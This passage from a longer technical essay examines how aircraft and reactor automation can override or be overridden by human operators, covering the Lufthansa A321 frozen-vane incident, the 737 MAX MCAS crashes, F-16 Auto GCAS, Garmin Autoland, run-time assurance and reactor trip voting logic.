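When the autopilot went off, Alpha MAX was 5.8 degrees, so the backward stick needed was 0.3/1.6, or about a fifth of full travel. This figure applies only to a steady state, not to the first seconds, when the co-pilot pulled up to three-quarters back and the nose still dropped. The crew needed more pull at higher speed because both thresholds fall as the Mach number rises. At Mach 0.79 they were holding the stick two-thirds back. If Alpha MAX falls below the frozen value, the fraction exceeds one, and even a full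 backward pull cannot stop the nose from dropping. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) describes this worst case.

The captain's input therefore prevailed, but only while he or his colleague kept pulling. The crew could not use trim to relieve the load, because the protection also limits nose-up trim. They could stop pulling only when the computers lost the data that the protection needed.

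### Removing data as an override

When the crew switched off ADR 2, the ELACs had already rejected ADR 3, so only ADR 1 remained, and its vane had also frozen. The computers still had no correct angle of attack, but they now had too little data to keep the protection running, and the aircraft dropped into alternate law. The autopilot and automatic trim worked again, and the crew spent the last hour of the flight getting used to the changed system and preparing to land.

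For this to work, somebody had to know that the protection was causing the descent, that false angles were triggering the protection, and that losing two data sources would end it. The crew found no suitable procedure in their handbook. The aircraft's fault display pointed to sensor 3, the one that worked, and maintenance staff first suggested switching that unit off if necessary. Staff on the ground had received the three angle-of-attack values automatically at 08:11, but took another 41 minutes to suggest that the other two vanes had frozen. The crew had time to exchange these messages only because they could still hold the aircraft level with the stick. At its peak rate of descent, 4,000 feet per minute, the aircraft would have fallen from 31,000 feet to sea level in under eight minutes.

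Airbus' *Temporary Revision TR286 issue 1.0 AOA Blocked* (2012) had already given a procedure for blocked vanes, but only for aircraft with either of two modifications. Pilots were to keep one ADR on and turn off the other two if they could not control a nose-down pitch even with the stick pulled fully back. The revision also listed earlier signs, including a protection band that jumps by more than 30 knots during a turn with the autopilot on. The Lufthansa captain saw something very similar before the descent began.

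In December 2014, a month after the incident, Airbus issued a similar procedure for the whole A320 family. An emergency directive from EASA required airlines to put it in the flight manual and inform all crews before the next flight. Airbus and EASA took similar steps for the A330 and A340. In May 2015, EASA also ordered airlines to replace captain's and first officer's vanes of types that seemed more susceptible to adverse weather.

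The procedure leaves a crew with much less to work out. They need to recognise the signs, but they do not need to know which vane is wrong, because turning off any two units stops the protection. They then fly on without hard protection against a real stall. The switches are meant for isolating a faulty unit, and nothing marked on them shows that they can also remove a function of the control law. Pilots of a Boeing 777 could use their guarded switch without choosing among data sources, but they would still have to realise that the computers were causing the trouble.

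## The Boeing 737 MAX and the limits of its cutout switches

The Boeing 737 MAX is only partly fly-by-wire. Among its main flight controls, only the wing spoilers work by wire, and cables connect the control column to the hydraulic units that move the elevators. Unlike the Lufthansa crew, its pilots had a pair of marked switches that cut off automatic trim. Even so, an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly forced down the noses of two of these aircraft, Lion Air 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 on 10 March 2019. Both crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

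### What MCAS did

The 737's tailplane, or horizontal stabiliser, tilts as a whole, and the elevators are hinged to its rear edge. Pilots tilt the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without a steady pull or push on the column. An electric motor moves the stabiliser when a pilot presses a switch on the control wheel or when a computer commands it. Pilots can also move it by hand by turning a trim wheel beside each seat. The cockpit scale runs from 0 units (full nose-down trim) to about 17, and one unit is one degree of tilt.

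The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a control law that moved the stabiliser. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (ASR-19-01, 2019) explains that the MAX's larger engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by trimming the nose down, which also made the column heavier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted.

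The aircraft has an angle-of-attack vane on each side and two flight control computers, each reading the vane on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, so MCAS relied on a single vane even when the two disagreed. The computers alternated from one flight to the next, according to the Indonesian accident investigators' *2018 035 PK LQP Final Report* (KNKT, 2019).

Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees, according to a press report reposted in the PPRuNe thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. Lion Air 610's flight recorder shows that one activation moved the stabiliser from 6.19 to 4.67 units in six seconds, or about 0.25 units per second. The captain then needed eight seconds on his trim switch to bring it back to 6.27, a rate of 0.20 units per second. At these rates, a full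 2.5-degree MCAS movement takes 10 seconds and a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to undo it.

The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately. When a pilot used the trim switch, MCAS reset itself, and if the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds later, it trimmed the nose down again. KNKT traces this behaviour to an assumption that pilots would always trim all the way back to neutral. A faulty vane can keep reading high whatever the pilot does, so each correction made another activation possible. If MCAS trims down for *m* seconds and the pilot then trims up for *p* seconds, the stabiliser's net movement in units is

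*net = 0.20p − 0.25m*

The pilot has to press the trim switch for a quarter longer than MCAS ran to cancel the stabiliser movement it caused. If the pilot presses for less time than that, the stabiliser ends up a little closer to full nose-down trim each time.

### Why pulling the column did not stop it

When an aircraft's nose drops unexpectedly, the pilot will pull back on the control column. On earlier 737s, this also stopped a runaway stabiliser, because switches linked to the column cut the signal to the trim motor whenever the stabiliser was moving against the pilot's pull.

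Pilots pull back on the control column on the way into a stall, so MCAS had to be able to trim the nose down during that pull. Boeing therefore modified the switching module on the first officer's side so that pulling back no longer interrupted the trim while MCAS was active. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019), a post on a specialist aviation blog, argues that this change alone should have raised the severity rating of an MCAS fault.

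Pilots could stop MCAS by holding the trim switch, which overrides any automatic trim command, or by using the cutout switches. Moving either cutout switch removes power from the trim motor, which stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim and leaves them with the hand wheel. On the previous generation of 737, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic trim, so pilots could disable it and still use electric trim.

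### The crew who landed

On 28 October 2018, maintenance staff in Denpasar fitted a repaired left angle-of-attack vane that read 21 degrees too high. That evening the aircraft flew to Jakarta as Lion Air 043. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight.

After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered this and several further activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The recorder indicates that they cut off the trim motor at about 10,000 feet. They restored it at about 17,000 feet, but the problem returned almost immediately and they cut off the motor again. They then trimmed with the hand wheel until they landed about 80 minutes later. A third pilot in the cockpit gave them one more person who could notice what the trim was doing.

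The pilots reported disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists the missing log entries among the contributing factors KNKT identified. An alert that the two vanes disagreed would have pointed engineers to the sensor, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional display, which about a fifth of airlines had chosen. Boeing had found this software error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. Engineers in Jakarta cleaned connectors, flushed air data lines and released the aircraft for its next flight.

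### Lion Air 610

A new crew took off at 06:20 the next morning with the same false reading and the same stick shaker. At 06:22:33 the flaps were fully retracted, and the stabiliser moved from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. The captain trimmed nose-up and asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them kept MCAS inactive, but nothing in the cockpit recording suggests that the crew knew this. Less than three minutes later they retracted the flaps again, without recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed.

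For more than five minutes the captain countered each activation with his trim switch, usually bringing the stabiliser back above 5 units. Meanwhile the first officer tried to deal with the airspeed warnings. The captain had asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed at 06:21:37, but the first officer did not start reading the checklist until 06:25:17. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the aircraft had a flight control problem, kept interrupting him with new headings.

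At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's account of the handover mentions no warning about the trim. The following minute went like this:

| Time | Event | Stabiliser afterwards | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:30:54 | The first officer takes control. | 5.4 units | |
| 06:31:00 | MCAS trims down for 8 seconds. | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:08 | He trims up for 1 second. | 3.5 | |
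| 06:31:15 | MCAS trims down for about 3 seconds, and he trims up for 1. | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:19 | He trims up for 4 seconds. | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS trims down for 8 seconds. | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:36 | He trims up for 2 seconds. | 1.3 | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS trims down for 4 seconds. | 0.3 | 93 lb |
| 06:31:46 | He trims up for 2 seconds. The aircraft is falling at over 10,000 feet per minute. | | |
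| 06:31:54 | The flight data recording ends. | | |

In that minute MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 24 seconds, the first officer trimmed it up for 10, and neither pilot touched the cutout switches. The first officer also pulled back with up to 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force but still could not hold the nose up. The certification rules limit the pull a test pilot may need to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, and 10 pounds for a long time.

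### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian crew had guidance that the Lion Air crews did not. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It told pilots to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

Soon after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right vane's. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, MCAS first moved the stabiliser at 08:40:00 local time, taking it from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain brought it back only to 2.4 units. Five seconds later, MCAS started again and took it down to 0.4.

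He then trimmed up for longer. A timeline posted in *DOWNFALL*, a thread on Airline Pilot Forums, shows the stabiliser reaching 2.3 units before the first officer called for the cutout switches at 08:40:35. At 08:40:41 MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move. The crew had disconnected the faulty function about 40 seconds after it first acted.

But the stabiliser was still 2.3 units short of its original position, and both pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. At the rate the captain's trim switch moved the stabiliser on Lion Air 610, another 11 or 12 seconds of electric trim would have returned it to that position. Less might have been enough, because an aircraft needs less nose-up trim as it speeds up. MCAS could not have interfered while a pilot held the switch. In a note in its directive, the FAA said that pilots could relieve the column forces with electric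 trim before using the cutout switches, but it did not require them to.

The first officer tried the hand wheel a little over a minute after calling for cutout and reported that it was not working.

### Why the trim wheel was so heavy

The stabiliser tilts on a hinge set towards its rear. A long threaded rod called a jackscrew raises and lowers the front, and the hand wheel turns the jackscrew through cables. To trim the nose up, the pilot has to wind the front of the stabiliser down.

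The pilots were also pulling the column, which raised the elevators at the back of the stabiliser. Air pressing down on the raised elevators, behind the hinge, pushed the front of the stabiliser up while the first officer was trying to wind it down. Satcom Guru (2019) explains that the air loads on the stabiliser and the elevators add together on the jackscrew when the aircraft is badly out of trim. Pulling harder to stay level therefore made the trim wheel harder to turn.

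High speed made the manual trim wheel harder to turn. With the tail surfaces at the same angles, the air load on them grows with the square of airspeed, so it is 1.85 times as great at 340 knots, the MAX's maximum operating speed, as at 250 knots. Ethiopian 302 exceeded 340 knots because the crew left the engines close to take-off power. They could have reduced the load on the wheel by easing their pull on the column, but the nose would have dropped while they turned the wheel.

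Over the next two and a half minutes the stabiliser drifted down to 2.1 units. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs at 08:43:11 that moved it back to 2.3, which means the crew had restored power to the motor, so MCAS could move the stabiliser again. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved it down to 1.0. The aircraft dived and hit the ground at about 500 knots, roughly half a minute after the crew's last use of electric trim.

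### What Boeing assumed about pilots

To judge how dangerous an MCAS fault would be, Boeing had pilots fly in an engineering simulator while the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed in these tests that pilots would easily recognise the movement, counter it with the ordinary controls without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force at once, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

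In the tests, pilots controlled the aircraft with the elevators alone and did not need the cutout switches. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation "major", one category below "hazardous". The rating affects how much protection against failure a system must have. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds.

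The tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the failed sensor that would cause it. A real failure also set off the stick shaker and produced warnings that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The test pilots had one clear symptom, while the Lion Air crew had several and began with the wrong checklist. The NTSB cites research showing that competing alarms can overload a pilot's attention and narrow it to a single alarm. The agency compares the two accidents with Air France 447, whose crew also received a succession of messages that did not help them find the cause.

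The assessment also overlooked repeated activations. KNKT concluded that these, together with the assumptions about the crew's response, made the "major" rating wrong. According to the press report on PPRuNe, after raising the limit to 2.5 degrees, Boeing did not update the safety assessment it sent to the FAA in time for the agency to reassess the change. Boeing had pilots evaluate the larger movement in a simulator in 2016 and kept the rating, but this was the same kind of test as before and could not reveal problems that the earlier test had left out.

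The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing and the makers of other airliners certified in the United States to redo any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for every alert that might accompany the fault. It also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking such assumptions, notify foreign regulators, and require cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alarms sound at once.

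### The redesign and the 2020 law

Boeing announced three changes to MCAS in 2019. It would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, it would activate only once in response to a false reading, and pilots would always be able to overcome its movement with the column. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but the aircraft can fly without MCAS, so the system can stay off when the readings differ.

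These changes let pilots counter MCAS again by pulling back on the control column, although pulling still doesn't switch it off. They also make it much less likely that an MCAS fault will force a crew to use the trim wheel, which is no easier to turn than before.

The review of the redesign also found a mistake in Boeing's analysis of a stabiliser runaway at low altitude. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board asked Boeing for a full explanation. The board eventually accepted Boeing's safety assessment of August 2020. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again that November, after 20 months on the ground, and required simulator training for its pilots.

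In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. The law also directed the FAA to require new safety assessments for significant changes to existing designs. These assessments were to use realistic pilot response times and cover a fault's effect on the whole aircraft, which addressed both the three-second assumption and the missing alarms.

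Another provision barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022 Congress exempted the last two MAX versions from that deadline. In return, it required them to have an additional, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. MAX aircraft already in service had to add both as well.

### Pilot training or design

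The flight on the evening before the Lion Air accident is the best evidence for blaming training. The same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew survived by using switches already in the cockpit. The first officer of Lion Air 610 had difficulty with manual flying in 2016 and a "wrong concept" of stall recovery in 2017, according to his training records. The captain's records include a remark that his cockpit teamwork needed improvement. Both men had more than 5,000 flying hours.

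The NTSB also held the crew and the airline partly responsible for the crash of Ethiopian 302. In December 2022, it published comments on the Ethiopian report, agreeing that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but disputing the claim that MCAS alone had made the aircraft impossible to recover. It said the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, and criticised their use of electric trim and thrust. It also criticised the airline's failure to prepare its pilots for the procedure in the FAA directive.

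According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the Ethiopian investigators attributed the accident to MCAS's reliance on one sensor and concluded that the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training. Their claim that there was no suitable procedure is hard to reconcile with the directive the FAA had issued four months earlier, although following its main instruction left this crew dependent on a trim wheel they could not turn. The case against the design is stronger for Lion Air. KNKT found both the design and the certification of MCAS inadequate, and neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had mentioned the system.

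The two explanations are compatible, and the NTSB accepted parts of both. Better training could have saved Ethiopian 302, since the captain only needed to hold the trim switch longer before the crew cut off the motor. But the NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. That crew was trained and had an extra pilot in the cockpit, but still went through several activations before finding the switches, and then turned the motor back on. A safety case that allowed pilots three seconds to respond was therefore unsound, however well an airline trained them.

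## Automation that takes control from the pilot

In the 737 MAX accidents, the automation was at fault and the crews were fit to fly. In May 2016, automation saved an F-16 over Arizona after its student pilot fainted in a turn of nearly 9 g at more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that his instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. At about the time of the third call, a computer rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

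The aircraft fell at an average of more than 900 feet per second, so a further delay of about three seconds would have used up the remaining height. The spoken warnings in the cockpit could not help, because an unconscious pilot cannot use their full authority over the aircraft.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

The computer was running the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which Lockheed Martin developed with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The US Air Force has used it since late 2014. The system repeats these steps throughout a flight:

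1. It uses navigation data and a model of the aircraft's performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares that path with a digital terrain map stored on board, allowing a safety buffer.
3. If the recovery path clears the terrain, it leaves the pilot in control.
4. If the path no longer clears the terrain and buffer, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.
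5. Once the aircraft is going to clear the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

Fighter pilots often point the nose at the ground on purpose, so a system that reacted only to the current path would keep interrupting them. Auto GCAS instead predicts the recovery maneuver, so it can wait to take control until there is almost no room left for one.

Engineers had to decide how long the automatic recovery system should wait before taking control. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. The engineers measured the timing as "time available", the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results they chose a criterion of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so an automatic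 recovery that starts with less time available should not interfere.

Hobbs and colleagues list three design priorities for the collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, in order: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. When these conflict, the earlier one takes precedence. To avoid doing harm, the system stays off during aerial refuelling, at very low speeds and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, it stays off during landings, and the pilot can select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying or turn the system off.

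The off switch helped win pilots' trust. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery when no collision was imminent, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Besides interrupting the current flight, a false activation may therefore leave a pilot without protection on a later one.

Auto GCAS could also cause a crash directly, by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground if the navigation system gave a false attitude. Separate checks look for missing signals and implausible data, and keep Auto GCAS off if they find a fault. This is acceptable because an F-16 can fly without it.

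Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those figures when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, so one of the two counts is probably older.

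Counting an event as a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy to accept if the pilot was unconscious, but less certain if the pilot was distracted and might have looked up in time. Even so, the benefit is large because the system addresses the main cause of death among F-16 pilots. Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75 per cent of those deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground.

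### Emergency autoland

Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, which is of little use if the pilot is still unconscious. Garmin's Autoland, a system for light aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, inform air traffic control by radio, land and stop on the runway. A pilot or passenger can start it with a dedicated button, or it can start by itself. A pilot can cancel it with the autopilot key or the autopilot disconnect button on the controls, but somebody must then fly the aircraft, so a passenger who cannot fly would have little reason to cancel it.

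The first reported emergency use of Garmin Autoland was on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport in Colorado. The aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet and Autoland activated automatically, according to FLYING's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the two pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged. FLYING attributes their decision to the complex flying conditions. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes a Garmin statement confirming the successful landing.

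The aircraft dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine reports that a workshop had fitted Autoland only ten months earlier. The flight showed that the system could complete a real emergency landing in an old aircraft, though one success is little evidence of how often it would fail. The pilots could also have taken over at any point if Autoland had made a mistake, whereas in the emergency people usually have in mind, nobody on board can fly.

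At 23,000 feet, people without supplemental oxygen can lose the ability to act within minutes, so it makes sense for the system to activate without waiting for proof that the pilots are unconscious. Activating early is much less risky because conscious pilots can cancel it with a button.

### Run-time assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, a design in which a simple, verified monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a safe backup when a limit is near. The complex controller can be conventional software, a neural network or a person. Hobbs and colleagues express the arrangement as a rule for choosing the command that reaches the machine:

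*command = backup command, if the switching condition is met; otherwise, the complex controller's command*

The design is attractive because engineers only have to prove that the monitor, the switching rule and the backup are safe, not the complex controller. They can also update the complex controller without repeating that proof. In the F-16, the pilot fills the role of the complex controller that nobody can verify.

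A state counts as safe only if the backup can still keep the machine within its limits from there, so the monitor has to check more than whether the machine is breaking a limit now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a computer is driving a test car towards a wall at speed *v*. The backup brakes at *a*, after a delay *τ* while the monitor reacts and the brakes take hold. The monitor must switch to the backup when the distance *d* to the wall falls to

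*d = vτ + v² / 2a*

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes take hold and 40 metres while braking. The monitor therefore has to switch 50 metres from the wall. This table shows how the rule can fail:

| Condition | Distance when the monitor switches | Speed on reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works as assumed | 50 m | 0 |
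| Wrong monitor: the speed sensor reads 16 m/s | 34 m | 12.8 m/s |
| Inadequate backup: a wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s² | 50 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Late switching: the monitor checks only once a second | As little as 30 m | 14.1 m/s |

In each of the faulty cases, the car hits the wall at more than 45 kilometres per hour, although the switching formula is correct. A larger margin would help, but it can make the monitor switch too early. If the designer always assumes a wet road, the monitor switches at 77 metres, 27 metres earlier than a dry road requires. The designers of Auto GCAS faced the same conflict between protecting the pilot and not interfering.

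An aircraft in flight has no backup manoeuvre that is safe indefinitely. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as a backup for fixed-wing aircraft, but this works only while the aircraft has enough thrust and fuel. After geese disabled both engines of US Airways 1549, no automatic manoeuvre could have kept it in the air.

The monitor also protects only what its designers set it to measure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises earlier work for focusing on immediate dangers such as collisions and leaving the drivable area. A command can pass checks for these dangers and still prevent the vehicle from completing its journey, for example by using too much of its remaining budget.

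### The same pattern in fly-by-wire

Fly-by-wire aircraft also have simpler control modes as backups. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, cites the Boeing 777, in which a complex controller runs alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. On an Airbus, normal law corresponds to the complex controller, and alternate or direct law to the backup. The computers act as the monitor by checking one another and their sensors.

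The main difference is that an Airbus changes control law when equipment fails, whereas Auto GCAS acts when the aircraft is near the ground. The Airbus backup is also safe only if the pilot can fly without the protections it lacks. The crew of Air France 447 stalled their aircraft after it dropped into alternate law.

Envelope protection reverses these roles, since the pilot is the complex controller and the computers set the limits. On both Qantas 72 and Lufthansa 1829, the monitor was wrong. The Lufthansa crew regained control by forcing the aircraft into the simpler control law themselves.

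### Whether a machine should be able to refuse a pilot

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The envelope protections did not prevent this because a steady descent stays within their limits.

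This is the strongest case against giving pilots unlimited authority. A system like Auto GCAS could have predicted the collision, but with the F-16's off switch, the co-pilot could have turned it off. Stopping him would have required a system he could not turn off, and the off switch helped F-16 pilots trust Auto GCAS.

The cockpit door had already raised the same problem. Airlines had strengthened their doors against hijackers and let the person inside refuse entry even to someone with the emergency code, which on this flight gave control of the door to the wrong person.

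Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose rules for when a person may overrule a machine's refusal. A user who accepts liability may insist on an order that is illegal or endangers only that user. The user may not insist on an order that endangers other people, because those people have not consented to the risk. In an emergency, the user may also insist on an order that would damage the machine.

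These rules would have let the A320 block the co-pilot's descent to protect its passengers. He intended to die, so liability would not have deterred him, and only a block he could not override could have worked. The rules would also let the pilot of a single-seat fighter overrule Auto GCAS, at least where nobody else is in danger.

Automation that overrides the pilot can be wrong about which action endangers people. The captain of US Airways 1549 deliberately descended into a river because he could not reach a runway. A collision avoidance system that he could not cancel might have treated the ditching as a crash and pulled the nose up, and with no thrust the aircraft would soon have run out of speed. Designers could add an exception for engine failure, but they would also have to foresee every other emergency in which hitting the ground or water is the best option left.

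The other main objection is false activation. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with complex systems, describe the danger in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024). Automation acts on a model of the world and has no way to check whether that model matches the real situation. It may therefore take an action that would be right in other circumstances, with enough authority to cause an accident and no explanation to the crew, much as MCAS did.

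Slavkovik and colleagues want machines to justify their refusals, but a pilot cannot read and dispute a justification in the second and a half before an F-16 hits the ground. Auto GCAS instead uses a manoeuvre that pilots already know from training, and it notifies them when a recovery starts and ends. Both measures help pilots understand what the aircraft is doing, but neither corrects a mistaken activation.

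Whether an absolute refusal would save lives depends on how often each kind of failure occurs. Let *m* be the share of flights that a pilot would crash deliberately and *s* the share of those crashes that the machine would prevent. Let *f* be the share of flights with a false takeover and *c* the share of false takeovers that end in a crash. The machine prevents more crashes than it causes only if

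*ms > fc*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot deliberately crashes one flight in 50 million, that an automated system would prevent 90 per cent of these crashes, and that one in ten false takeovers would be fatal. To prevent more fatal crashes than it caused, the system would have to take over falsely on fewer than one flight in 5.6 million. The fault behind Qantas 72 was about as rare, if flights last five hours on average, and Airbus's tests had missed it. A manufacturer would find it very hard to show before entry into service that a new system met this standard.

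One alternative is to let people on the ground take control by radio, since they might recognise a murderous pilot when the aircraft's computers could not, but anyone who hijacked the link would gain the same control. If the crew could cut the link to stop a hijacker, a murderous pilot could cut it too. Auto GCAS is less vulnerable to remote hijacking because it uses an onboard terrain map and needs no command from the ground.

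The evidence supports automation that takes over when a pilot is incapacitated or has not seen the danger, as long as an alert pilot can cancel it. The case for automation that no pilot can cancel is much weaker, although only that kind could have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot.

### Flying with one pilot at the controls

On an airliner, each pilot already serves as a check on the other. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone for two hours or more during cruise while the other slept. EASA, the European regulator, commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

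EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) concludes that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The researchers, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, used surveys, interviews and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

Detecting an incapacitated pilot was one of the main problems. An earlier simulation suggested that a fellow pilot takes 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras, eye trackers and heart monitors were not accurate enough to match this, particularly when a pilot was only partly incapacitated. A colleague can see someone sweating or making illogical inputs, and can ask what is wrong. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few to check in cruise, when even a healthy pilot may make none for a long time.

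Grogginess can impair the other pilot's judgement for up to 35 minutes after waking, so the autopilot would need to keep the aircraft safe in the meantime. The researchers doubted that pilots would obey a rule to wait for the grogginess to pass during an emergency, and most participants in one experiment had difficulty following it. Even a toilet break could leave the aircraft without a fully capable pilot, and healthy pilots go only a little more than two hours between breaks on average.

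A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

The study left open the possibility that flying with one pilot at the controls could be safe enough. The researchers could not judge how well some planned systems would work because manufacturers had not given them the details. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, goes further, arguing that automation cannot compensate for a missing pilot without compromising safety. Its members have an interest in keeping two pilots at the controls, but the problems it lists, including workload, fatigue and incapacitation, largely match those in the study.

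EASA accepted that reduced crews had not been justified with current cockpits. It now wants manufacturers to develop better monitoring and workload aids for two-pilot cockpits and prove their benefit there before anyone uses them to justify leaving one pilot alone.

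## Stopping a nuclear reactor and keeping it safe afterwards

EASA's main worry about a lone airline pilot was that nobody could act if that pilot failed. Nuclear engineers decided decades ago to rely instead on automatic equipment to stop the reactor, with operators as backup. A reactor is in one way easier to stop than an aircraft, because its chain reaction can end within seconds. But the shutdown equipment may fail when needed, and the fuel still needs cooling afterwards.

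### How a reactor trip works

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium nuclei, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, and inserting enough of them ends the chain reaction. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, the rods hang above the core and electromagnets hold them up. A reactor trip, or scram, then works like this:

1. Several sensors, often four, measure each important quantity, such as reactor power, coolant pressure or the water level in the steam generators.
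2. Each sensor's channel compares the reading with a set limit and sends a trip signal if the reading crosses it.
3. Logic circuits order a trip if at least two of the four channels are sending that signal.
4. Two circuit breakers on the supply to the electromagnets open.
5. The rods fall into the core under their own weight, typically within two or three seconds.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains that the breakers are in series, so either one can cut the power and drop the rods. A power failure or a broken supply wire also drops them. The designers thus arranged the system so that the most likely electrical failures stop the reactor.

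In a boiling-water reactor the rods enter from below, so gravity works against them, and water stored under high pressure drives them in.

The operators' manual trip enters this sequence at step 4. A switch in the control room acts directly on the breakers, bypassing the sensors, the limits and the vote, so it can stop the reactor even if all four channels are wrong.

### What voting can and cannot do

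Suppose each channel has a chance *p* of failing to respond when it should, and the channels fail independently. A two-out-of-four system misses a trip only if three or four channels fail:

*P = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴*

The 4 counts the ways of choosing which three channels fail. If *p* is 0.001, *P* is about 4 in a billion.

Real channels are not independent, because they may contain the same model of sensor and the same technicians may calibrate them from the same instructions. A simple way to allow for common-cause failure is to assume that a share *β* of each channel's failures comes from causes that disable all the channels at once. This adds a chance *βp* that they all fail together. If *β* is 5 per cent, the added chance is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, which is about 12,500 times the chance from independent failures alone. In a fleet of 100 reactors that each need one trip a year, independent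 failures alone would cause a missed trip about once in 2.5 million years, but adding common-cause failures shortens that to about once in 200 years.

Voting also has to limit false stops. The table below assumes that each channel has a 1 per cent chance of sending a false trip signal at a given moment, independently of the others. All the inputs are invented.

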